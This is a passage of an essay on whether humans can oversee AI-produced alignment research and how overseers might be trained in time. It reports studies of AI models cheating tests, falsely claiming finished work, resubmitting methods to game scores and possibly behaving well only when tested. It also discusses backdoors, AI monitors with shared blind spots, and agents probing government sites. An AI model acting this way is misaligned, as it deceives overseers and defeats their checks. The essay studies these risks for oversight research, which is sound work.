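| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group clearly got better or worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, and suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using it.

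The Norwegian result is less reassuring about beginners. They might have been expected to improve in the roughly 17 months, on average, between their first and last phases, but they hadn't clearly done so after adjustment for differences between patients. The AI could have slowed their learning without making them worse than when they started. But three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

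### Programmers who learned with an assistant

The most direct test of beginners using AI comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code none of them had used before. Afterwards they took a quiz on Trio without AI.

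The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper gives this as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.) The AI group was not clearly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most to check what an AI has written. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that the group without AI did much of its learning by fixing those errors.

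They also watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
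| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The top three groups averaged about 69% and the bottom three about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The groups were also very small.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Sean Goedecke criticises the finding on speed. Half of the AI group spent time retyping the AI's code by hand, and he calculates that the others were about 25% faster than people without AI. Excluding people based on their behaviour undoes the random assignment, so his figure is only suggestive. He also notes that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model.

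His more interesting objection is that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they finish more tasks. Suppose a programmer with AI learns 75% as much per task as she would without it. She learns the same amount in total if she completes about 1.33 times as many tasks. At 1.25 times as many she learns about 94% as much, and at twice as many she learns 50% more. This assumes that each task teaches her something new. If some lessons come only from struggling with a problem, she could miss them however many tasks she finishes.

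The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants had little reason to care about Trio once it was over. Of the 52 participants, 29 had at least seven years' coding experience, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, calls the group mostly junior.

Other trials, collected in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), have produced mixed results. In one with 211 participants, those given an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without AI, and most of the gain remained after a week. The participants who gained most had asked the AI for explanations. Those who had asked it to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

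A trial with about 1,000 secondary school students gives stronger evidence that the type of help matters, because the researchers assigned it at random. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on the exam that followed. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice and showed no clear sign of harm in the exam.

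A doctoral student with a team of research agents could apply this by asking for hints too. When a result looks odd, she could write down her own explanation and an experiment to test it before she lets the agents diagnose the problem. This would take extra time on each result, which her supervisor would have to accept.

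## What must an overseer of AI-produced alignment research be able to judge?

A doctoral student who writes down her own explanation of a problem before her agents diagnose it can compare it with theirs. An overseer who receives dozens of finished papers a week doesn't have time to do this for each one, so she needs other ways to tell whether they are right. She can check some alignment research by running another experiment or verifying a proof, but she can judge the rest only by thinking about it and arguing with colleagues.

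### Sorting research by how people check it

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" research, people mainly check whether a score improved, such as how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong. In "normal science", they have to interpret the results but can test their interpretations with experiments or formal mathematics. In "conceptual research", they have to decide before they can use either test. Einstein's work on relativity took a huge conceptual leap, but it was not conceptual research by this definition because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

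Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science. Alignment experiments have an advantage over biology, since researchers can look inside a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed. He thinks the record on conceptual research is much weaker, because people in fields such as philosophy often keep disagreeing however long they argue.

Carlsmith puts experiments and proofs in the same category, but an overseer needs different skills to judge them. Suppose agents report that a new training method makes a small model lie less under pressure. The overseer must decide whether the model became more honest or only learned to score well. A model that answers everything vaguely will tell fewer lies, for instance, so she should check whether it still gives clear answers to neutral questions. She can also run it on a test the agents never saw, and repeat the training to see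 whether the gain persists. People can learn to judge such claims by predicting the results of these checks, because they find out within hours whether they were right.

Suppose agents prove that a detector will catch every backdoor of a certain type, where a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. If they write the proof in a language that a computer can check, the overseer doesn't have to verify the steps, but she still has to decide whether the theorem covers the danger she cares about. It might assume that attackers choose triggers at random, when a real attacker would look for one that the detector misses. She could practise on theorems that other people have shown to be too narrow, by trying to find the counterexample before she sees it. A counterexample shows that a theorem is too narrow, though failing to find one doesn't prove that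 it is broad enough.

A conceptual task would be to judge whether a hundred experiments on today's models justify trusting a far more capable one. The more capable model might recognise tests and behave well only during them, and experiments on weaker models can't rule this out. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments to test whether people can find them with help from AI, and overseers could train on the same material. They could also study old arguments about AI that were untestable when made but that researchers have since begun to test, such as arguments about whether a model would deceive its trainers, though there aren't many of these yet.

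### When approval is a poor guide

The plan to automate alignment research could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it, according to Bowkis and colleagues. The research is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next AI system is scheming. Their argument that this estimate could be badly wrong goes roughly as follows:

1. The assessment depends on some tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge badly.
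2. On these tasks, human approval doesn't show that the work is correct, so AI systems trained to win approval can end up making the mistakes that people miss.
3. AI systems may also make mistakes that human researchers wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
4. Many pieces of evidence may depend on the same mistaken assumption, so they can all mislead together.
5. Nobody can safely test the assessment by deploying the system and waiting to see whether it does harm.

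A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to judge. Most people couldn't define what makes something a picture of a bus, but they can easily recognize one. It is much harder to judge how much an honesty test on one model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues also list dividing effort among research directions, a form of strategic judgment, as a task that people judge badly.

They imagine an agent making a mistake that a human wouldn't, saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could give the test away to the model taking it. This mistake is easy to spot once somebody thinks of it. They expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch overall, but they support this with reasons rather than measurements. They do cite evidence that current systems misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and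 GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

A shared assumption can change the estimate enormously. Suppose an overseer starts with a 20% risk that a model is scheming, then reads ten papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 4,096, which is a risk of about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rest on the same false assumption and therefore reveal nothing. The risk is then about

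0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%,

or roughly 80 times as high. An overseer could go through every paper, find no mistake in any of them, and still get this wrong.

Most sciences can recover from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but the mistake harmed no one and later experiments corrected it. If overseers wrongly approve a dangerous AI system, the correction could come too late. This concern applies to the final decision to deploy, not to every earlier experiment, since researchers can safely find many mistakes by testing weaker models.

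Bowkis and colleagues think that choosing and training human judges more carefully would help, but probably not enough, because human judgment has limits that training can't remove. They are more interested in methods such as breaking a question into smaller ones or having AI systems debate it in front of a person. They concede that people would still have to judge some of the smaller questions, so overseers would need research judgment even with these methods.

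### Is it easier to check research than to do it?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,633 may require trying 24 prime numbers, but checking that 89 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. If this is also true of research, a few people could oversee many AI agents.

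John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks people can delegate only what they understand well enough to check. One of his examples is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, and warm air from outside leaks into the house to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it good reviews. Someone who understood the airflow would know to measure the temperature in the rest of the house.

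Leike and Wentworth could both be right about different kinds of research. A reviewer can check a proposed factorisation of a number by multiplying the factors, but a research paper can go wrong in many ways, and the reviewer has to think of the right one to find the error. Carlsmith points out that anyone who expects people to solve alignment without AI must believe that people can recognise good alignment research. He adds that people usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to do good work, and may not have the same reason to trust an AI system.

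Checking research can also be much easier than doing it and still not be reliable enough. Suppose one in ten AI-produced results has a serious flaw, flaws occur independently, and a safety assessment needs ten sound results. If nobody checks them, there is a 65% chance that at least one is flawed. In the *BMJ*'s trial, trained reviewers found about a third of the major errors. An overseer who caught a third of the flawed results, and never rejected a sound one, would lower the chance only to 51%. She would have to catch nine in ten to lower it to about 10%.

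In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer suggests training AI systems to seek the truth, so that they follow the evidence even when it contradicts their developers. Overseers could then start with fewer correct beliefs about alignment, because the AI systems could correct the mistaken ones later.

The overseers would still have to decide whether the training had worked, which means evaluating the process that produced the research as well as the research itself. Carlsmith illustrates the distinction with a detective who can't fully check an alibi but doubts that the suspect could have invented one so detailed. Developers could similarly train a system on easy physics problems, check its answers to harder ones, and infer how well it would do on problems too hard for them to check. Carlsmith warns that this doesn't work if the system is deliberately misleading its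 evaluators. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even with an honest system, nobody can directly measure how well the training carries over to questions whose answers people can't evaluate. So under Clymer's proposal, an overseer could be wrong about more things, but a mistake about the training would be far more serious.

### Automated researchers against 28 people

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* is a good test of the easiest kind of oversight, because it relied on benchmarks for most of the checking. For each of ten failures, such as deception, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again.

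The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed. If the original model scored 0.58 on a benchmark and the trained one scored 0.79, the share would be

(0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 50%.

For each failure, the researchers combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement.

The 28 people had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities too much.

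This comparison heavily favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges. The agents could learn from their scores, while each person's idea got a single attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, and the top scorer in so many noisy tests will usually look better than it is. If all 150 were equally good and their scores had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was.

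Still, overseers may not need to supply the ideas for this type of research. The researchers started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both sets did about equally well. But all the agents received human knowledge through a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled. In a single test on one failure, removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

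People did much of their judging before the agents started. They inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark to check that the official answers were right and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the task. They also chose several different benchmarks for each failure. This mattered because when agents optimised for only one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Deciding whether a set of benchmarks captures what we mean by honesty is much closer to conceptual research than checking individual questions is.

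An overseer also has to examine the results behind a "pass". All ten winning methods passed a check for damage to the model's general abilities, yet scores for following instructions fell in all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the test had only 200 questions, too few to rule out chance as the cause of a drop that size in any one model. But ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, even though some of the runs started from the same model. An overseer needs to understand sampling error to notice this, but she doesn't need to have invented a training method.

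An AI monitor, also running Opus 4.8, caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most often, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck. The monitor found no cheating in the winning methods. But Claude models did the research, looked for cheating and carried out the final behavioural audits, so they may have shared blind spots, the kind of correlation that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

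In an early trial of something closer to the full plan, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a behavioural audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had been optimising for audits of this kind, which covered only failures that people already knew to look for.

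### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that no benchmark could score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the submission's original authors to review the result. One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and extra computing power for experiments.

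The agents handled all the engineering, and the authors thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones. But on a scale of 1 to 6, the paper on personality got a 2 and the paper on detection got a 1. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, then argued in its paper that the kind of detector it had looked for couldn't exist. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same problems.

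An overseer who read only the finished papers could have rejected them, but too late to save the projects. To save them, she would have had to recognise on the first day that one weak experiment was no reason to drop a promising idea. The student in the invented project faced the same sort of decision in week ten, but an overseer of many agents might have to make it several times a day.

The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance and raised most of the objections that the human authors later made. But it listed serious objections alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether any of the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

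### What the human judges knew

Kirgis and colleagues published the authors' reviews in full, so readers can see what kind of knowledge each objection drew on. The classification in the second column is rough.

| Objection | Knowledge behind it | Did the agent's final AI review raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| A few failed attempts can't show that no detector of this kind works | General reasoning | Yes |
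| The five personality traits looked hand-picked | General research methods | Yes |
| The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | General research methods | In part |
| The recommended detector was very close to existing ones | The literature | In part |
| The agent rebuilt a rival method although its code was public | The literature | In part |
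| One comparison lacked a model trained on ordinary instructions | How researchers in this area design controls | Not in the published comparison |

Much of the case against the two papers therefore came from general reasoning and knowledge of earlier research, and less of it came from hands-on experience. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detection paper, wrote that in his own experience the signals the agent had tried don't work. His experience therefore supported the agent's individual results, and he rejected the paper largely because it generalised from them to every possible signal. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, drew on something like experience when he blamed the agent's small, home-made datasets for its failure to produce certain kinds of misbehaviour, which he called "finicky to elicit".

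Knowledge of the field also helped Africa see what was worth keeping. The agent had found that a model could pick up the style of a misaligned model without starting to give misaligned answers. Africa thought this was significant because researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, and he knew of no public paper with the agent's result. An outsider might have found the result unsurprising.

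The reviewers could also tell which objections were fatal, and the AI reviewer was much worse at this. They may have learned this by spending months on the same questions. But they may also have been harsher than other experts, because they knew an AI system had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked in an aside that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, which the agent had never seen.

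These results don't settle the disagreement between Leike and Wentworth. Reviewing took far less time than the original research, as Leike would expect, but Wentworth could say the reviewers were able to check the agents' papers because they had already done that research themselves. For Clymer's proposal, the results are more encouraging about the agents' honesty than about their judgment. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments failed. But one agent drew a sweeping conclusion from very little evidence.

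The study covers only two papers, one of which is about alignment. It also doesn't show how much of the reviewers' knowledge was necessary, because nobody with less of it judged the same papers. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, with the expert's verdict used as the correct answer. The two reviews could serve as those verdicts. Researchers could give the agents' papers, mixed with some good ones, to people who know the literature but have never run experiments like those in the papers, and see whether they find the fatal flaws.

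## Can overseers be trained before alignment research is automated?

If finding the fatal flaw in an AI agent's paper takes hands-on experience, future overseers need to get that experience while people still run the experiments. The shortest training programmes for alignment researchers last about ten weeks, and a doctorate can take six years. Whether there is enough time depends on how much training overseers need and how soon alignment research is automated.

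### Ten weeks, or a year

Most of the published evidence on short training comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced researchers. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the main programme is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and also get help from a research manager. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one. The programme and extension together take roughly 9 to 15 months, including a gap of about two weeks between them.

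MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort so far. It has since moved to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026), so it could train about 360 fellows a year if every cohort were that big.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, assesses in detail what fellows in that cohort could do. The fellows rated their own research taste on a ten-point scale at the start and end of the program. A 1 meant needing a lot of guidance, a 5 meant being able to tell when a project was stuck but not necessarily how to find a better direction, an 8 meant usually being able to find and pursue good directions alone, and a 10 meant being able to lead a team. The average rating rose by 1.35 points.

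That is a noticeable gain for a few months, but the fellows rated themselves, and there was no comparison group. Halfway through, their mentors rated their taste at 7.2 on average, which would make the typical fellow nearly independent. However, MATS (2026) analyzed four later cohorts and found that mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate that fellow highly on all of them. A single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in ratings. The 7.2 for taste may therefore reflect little more than how pleased the mentors were with the fellows' work.

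Mentors in the winter cohort also predicted what 56 of the fellows could achieve within a year if they wanted to. They thought 43 could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job on an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a new research organisation. The mentors making these predictions had chosen the fellows themselves.

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. This doesn't show how much the training helped, because MATS is very selective. For the summer 2026 cohort, about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants received offers. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 37% of fellows said that without MATS they would most likely have been doing alignment research anyway, mostly without a mentor. MATS is still trying to measure its own effect, and its job advertisement *Impact Analyst* lists the marginal value of fellows and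 mentors as the main question for the role.

In an optional 2025 survey by MATS, alumni most often named increased research or technical skill as a benefit (32 people), just ahead of a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). Alumni who had done well were probably more likely to reply.

Employers are less sure that ten or twelve weeks is enough. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, who described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Some also said three-month projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does good work only under close supervision.

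The earlier arithmetic on feedback gives a similar answer. A fellow who runs five experiments a week could show in 12 weeks that she makes good choices 70% of the time rather than 50%, but showing a 60% success rate would take about nine months. With the extension, she could therefore collect useful evidence about her tactical judgment, but at three projects a year she would finish only two to four, which would teach her very little about choosing research directions.

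The nine to 15 months also exclude what fellows learned before they arrived, so the lead time is longer for someone starting from nothing. In the winter cohort, 28% had or were studying for a doctorate, and another 30% had or were studying for a master's degree. MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety, but it told applicants that its ideal candidate had done technical research at postgraduate level.

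### The other routes

Anthropic runs a similar programme, with tracks in safety research and other subjects. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists its length as four months and the next cohort's expected start as January 2027. Applicants need strong Python skills but not a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience.

University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* reports that over 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers. Anthropic offered full-time jobs to 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts. A job offer is better evidence than a self-rating, since the company had watched the fellows work for months and would bear the consequences of a bad hire. But it shows that they can do research in a team, which is less demanding than deciding whether to rely on a safety assessment. The programme began as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows and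 now takes several cohorts a year.

A doctorate takes a little under six years in the United States and three to four in Britain, which gives people much more time to see projects through. It is hard to say how many alignment researchers universities produce. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 14 university groups that work on technical AI safety, with about 125 full-time researchers between them. If 100 of those were doctoral students who took five years each, about 20 would graduate each year. Feldon's results are a reason not to assume that all of them would have good judgment.

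People can also learn on the job at an AI company or a safety organisation. This route has no fixed length, but two or three years is a reasonable guess, since that is how long the NIH's doctors spent as trainees. Beginners struggle to get these jobs, though. The people MATS interviewed said that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hire people who already need little supervision. Many researchers therefore get a job only after training elsewhere.

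### Six hundred researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the AI safety field had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 people worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The analysis estimates the size of each organisation from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and fits a growth rate of 21% a year for technical researchers. At that rate, the field would add about 125 technical researchers in 2026.

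The true number may be higher. One commenter noticed that the author's estimates for earlier years had all gone up since the 2022 version, and calculated that if the pattern continued, the true total could be 1.5 to 2 times as large. The author accepted that the count might be too low for Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have been growing fast.

Still, MATS alone could soon train nearly three times as many people a year as the field has been adding. Unless employers start hiring much faster, many of those people will not find a place to keep learning. The count of 600 also includes everyone from new recruits to team leaders, so the number who could oversee automated research today is much smaller.

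### Targets and forecasts

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, about 15 months from December 2026. The date is the company's goal, not a forecast. The target also concerns AI research in general, so a system could meet it by making models more capable while remaining poor at the conceptual parts of alignment research.

The organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years (late 2027 to late 2030). They expected research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important over the same period. These were impressions from 23 interviews, some of them about policy jobs, and nobody has yet checked how well MATS's similar 2024 report predicted demand.

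*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a much later date, 2050, for artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is the median expert's forecast, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over most alignment research long before it could outperform 90% of lawyers and accountants, so the 2050 forecast does not contradict OpenAI's target and is a poor deadline for training overseers.

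The table below shows who would finish in time if each programme started in January and learning on the job took two to three years.

| Route | Time needed | Finish if they start in January 2027 | By March 2028? | By the end of 2030? | Finish if they start in January 2029 | By the end of 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, main programme | 10–12 weeks | March 2027 | Yes | Yes | March 2029 | Yes |
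| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | End of April 2027 | Yes | Yes | End of April 2029 | Yes |
| MATS with extension | 9–15 months | September 2027 to April 2028 | Yes, unless the extension lasts a full year | Yes | September 2029 to April 2030 | Yes |
| Job at a laboratory | 2–3 years | January 2029 to January 2030 | No | Yes | January 2031 to January 2032 | No |
| British doctorate | 3–4 years | January 2030 to January 2031 | No | Only if it takes three years | 2032 to 2033 | No |
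| American doctorate | About 6 years | Around the end of 2032 | No | No | Around the end of 2034 | No |

Everyone would finish well before 2050, whichever year they started, and nobody who waits until 2029 can be ready by March 2028.

The training routes that meet the earliest date give people the least experience of choosing problems. If OpenAI hits its target, newly trained overseers will have about a year of experience running experiments, plus whatever they learned before. They could probably check whether a benchmark gain was real, but relying on them to decide whether a hundred such gains justify trusting a more capable model would be much riskier.

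Automation will also probably be gradual, so someone who isn't trained by March 2028 could still be useful in 2030, though she may have had fewer chances to learn by doing.

### How fast can training grow?

More money can pay for more fellows, but they also need mentors. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 95% of mentors told Rocket and colleagues that taking another fellow would slow their own projects. A simple model shows how this might limit growth. Its figure of 100 mentors matches MATS's summer cohort, but all its other numbers are invented.

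Suppose each mentor takes *r* trainees a year, and a share *s* of them become mentors themselves *d* years after they start. If nobody leaves, the number of mentors in year *t* is

*M*<sub>t</sub> = *M*<sub>t−1</sub> + *rs* × *M*<sub>t−d</sub>.

Each mentor takes two trainees a year (*r* = 2), and one trainee in four becomes a mentor (*s* = 0.25) after three years (*d* = 3).

| Year | Mentors | New trainees | Total trainees so far |
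|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 4 | 150 | 300 | 900 |
| 5 | 200 | 400 | 1,300 |
| 6 | 250 | 500 | 1,800 |
| 7 | 325 | 650 | 2,450 |

The programme can't grow for the first three years. If it starts in 2027, the first new mentors arrive in 2030, so any plan for March 2028 depends on people who can already teach. After that, the programme grows quickly, so starting two years later would reduce the number of people trained by the end of year seven from 2,450 to 1,300.

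Giving each mentor four trainees instead of two would immediately double the number of trainees. But in its survey of alumni, MATS found that the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. If doubling the load halved the share of trainees who became mentors, it would produce no more mentors than before.

Starting to teach sooner would help more. If trainees could become mentors after one year instead of three, the programme would have 225 mentors in its third year instead of 100. Some evidence suggests that trainees could teach this early. In the same survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. In Feldon's biology laboratories, students also seemed to learn from postdocs and senior students. A fellow who finished last year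 can teach a newcomer how to check for a bug, but she has seen too few projects succeed or fail to teach much about choosing them.

Mentors may not be as scarce as the model assumes, either. MATS had about three fellows per mentor in winter 2023–24 and 1.2 in summer 2026, though some projects now have several mentors. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts. MATS may have kept up its standards, or mentors may be comparing fellows with one another and would rate a weaker group about the same.

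### The case for training people now

The best argument for training many people now is that the field would lose little by starting too early. If automation arrives in 2028, the field will have a few hundred more people who can check experiments. If it does not arrive until 2035, those people will have had years to develop strategic judgment and teach others. If the field waits, it could miss the last period in which beginners run their own experiments.

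Critics can reply that the field would be training people for work that AI is about to take over. When interviewed, employers mostly wanted what MATS calls "Iterators", who quickly run experiments within an established research programme. But most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. A fellowship that mainly teaches people to run experiments quickly could give them the wrong skills.

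This is a good objection to some kinds of training, but not to starting early. A fellowship could have people run fewer experiments to completion and spend the time saved predicting results, finding planted flaws and deciding which of an agent's projects to stop. Fellows would still need some projects of their own, since nobody has shown that judging alone is enough.

The shortage of jobs is harder to answer. A fellow who can't find work in the field loses feedback and contact with people who know the latest research. Training several hundred people a year makes more sense if someone also pays for them to continue afterward, for example through longer extensions or part-time work reviewing AI-produced papers.

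### Could better tools shorten the wait?

The opposite view is that training will get faster. The Navy's Digital Tutor got students to expert level at some tasks in 16 weeks, and AI tutors might do something similar for research. If training takes *L* years today and better tools will cut it to *L*′ years, someone who waits *w* years for the tools will be ready sooner only if

*w* + *L*′ < *L*.

Someone who waits a year for better training tools will finish later than someone who starts a nine-month programme now, even if the tools can train people instantly. Waiting is faster than starting a six-year doctorate now if the new training takes less than five years. So the prospect of better tools is a reason to hesitate before starting a long programme, but not a short one. People who have already started can also use the tools when they become available.

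A stronger version of the argument is that better tools, such as AI debate or the truth-seeking systems Clymer hopes for, will reduce how much judgment overseers need, which would make much of today's training unnecessary.

But somebody would still have to judge whether the tools work, and better tools may even make judgment more valuable. The people MATS interviewed reported that senior engineers were far more effective with AI coding agents than junior ones, because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Juniors often accepted what the agent wrote, and somebody then had to rewrite it. These were managers' impressions of engineering, but checking an agent's research seems likely to be similar.

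### Relying on the experts who already exist

Instead of training many overseers, AI developers could test a few hundred alignment researchers on flawed papers and give the job to those who do well. Only people who are experienced today will have finished more than a few projects by March 2028. Several kinds of evidence also favour choosing people with good judgment over trying to create it. ICML found good reviewers with a single trial review, and the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters mostly stayed the best.

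Selecting people to train as overseers would require a direct test of research judgment, because other information is a poor guide. The information in MATS applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants, depending on the cohort. A general coding test predicted who got into the programme but not how mentors later rated them.

Mentoring also takes experts' time away from other work. If each of the 120 fellows in a cohort needed four hours of a mentor's time a week, the total would be 480 hours a week, the equivalent of 12 full-time researchers. Those hours would come from some of the most experienced people in the field, who could otherwise spend them on alignment research or on learning to oversee agents.

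A small group of experts may not be able to keep up with automated research. In the test of automated researchers on ten alignment failures, agents tried 1,601 methods. Spending one hour on each would take one person 40 weeks. Experts could review only the most important results and leave the rest to AI monitors, but they would then depend on the monitors to identify those results. A small group from the same few organisations may also share mistaken assumptions that more reviewers with different backgrounds could catch.

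For the next year or two, though, existing experts will have to do most of the overseeing. Mentoring seems to take a modest amount of their time by comparison. Training 120 people takes the time of twelve researchers, about 2% of the field's total.

### Slowing down to gain time

If overseers can't learn fast enough, AI companies or governments could slow AI development until the overseers catch up. A slowdown would help whichever training route turned out to be necessary. It would also give researchers time to see which of today's results hold up, which would provide new and experienced overseers with feedback that no course can offer.

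At least one company can pause training. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks, a fifth of the length of MATS's shortest programme. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI had paused again and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI paused to deal with security problems, not to give anyone time to learn.

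How long a slowdown would have to last depends on the kind of training. If automated research would otherwise arrive in March 2028, a one-year delay would let someone who starts a laboratory job in January 2027 get two years' experience. A three-year doctorate would need a delay of nearly two years, and an American doctorate would need nearly five years. In the mentor model, a delay until March 2029 would add no new mentors, because the first arrive in 2030.

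Opponents of a slowdown also point out that one company's pause may only let its rivals catch up. A long delay would probably require companies to agree to it or governments to impose it. A fellowship can add another cohort without anyone's agreement, so even people who favour a slowdown have a reason to start training overseers before it happens.
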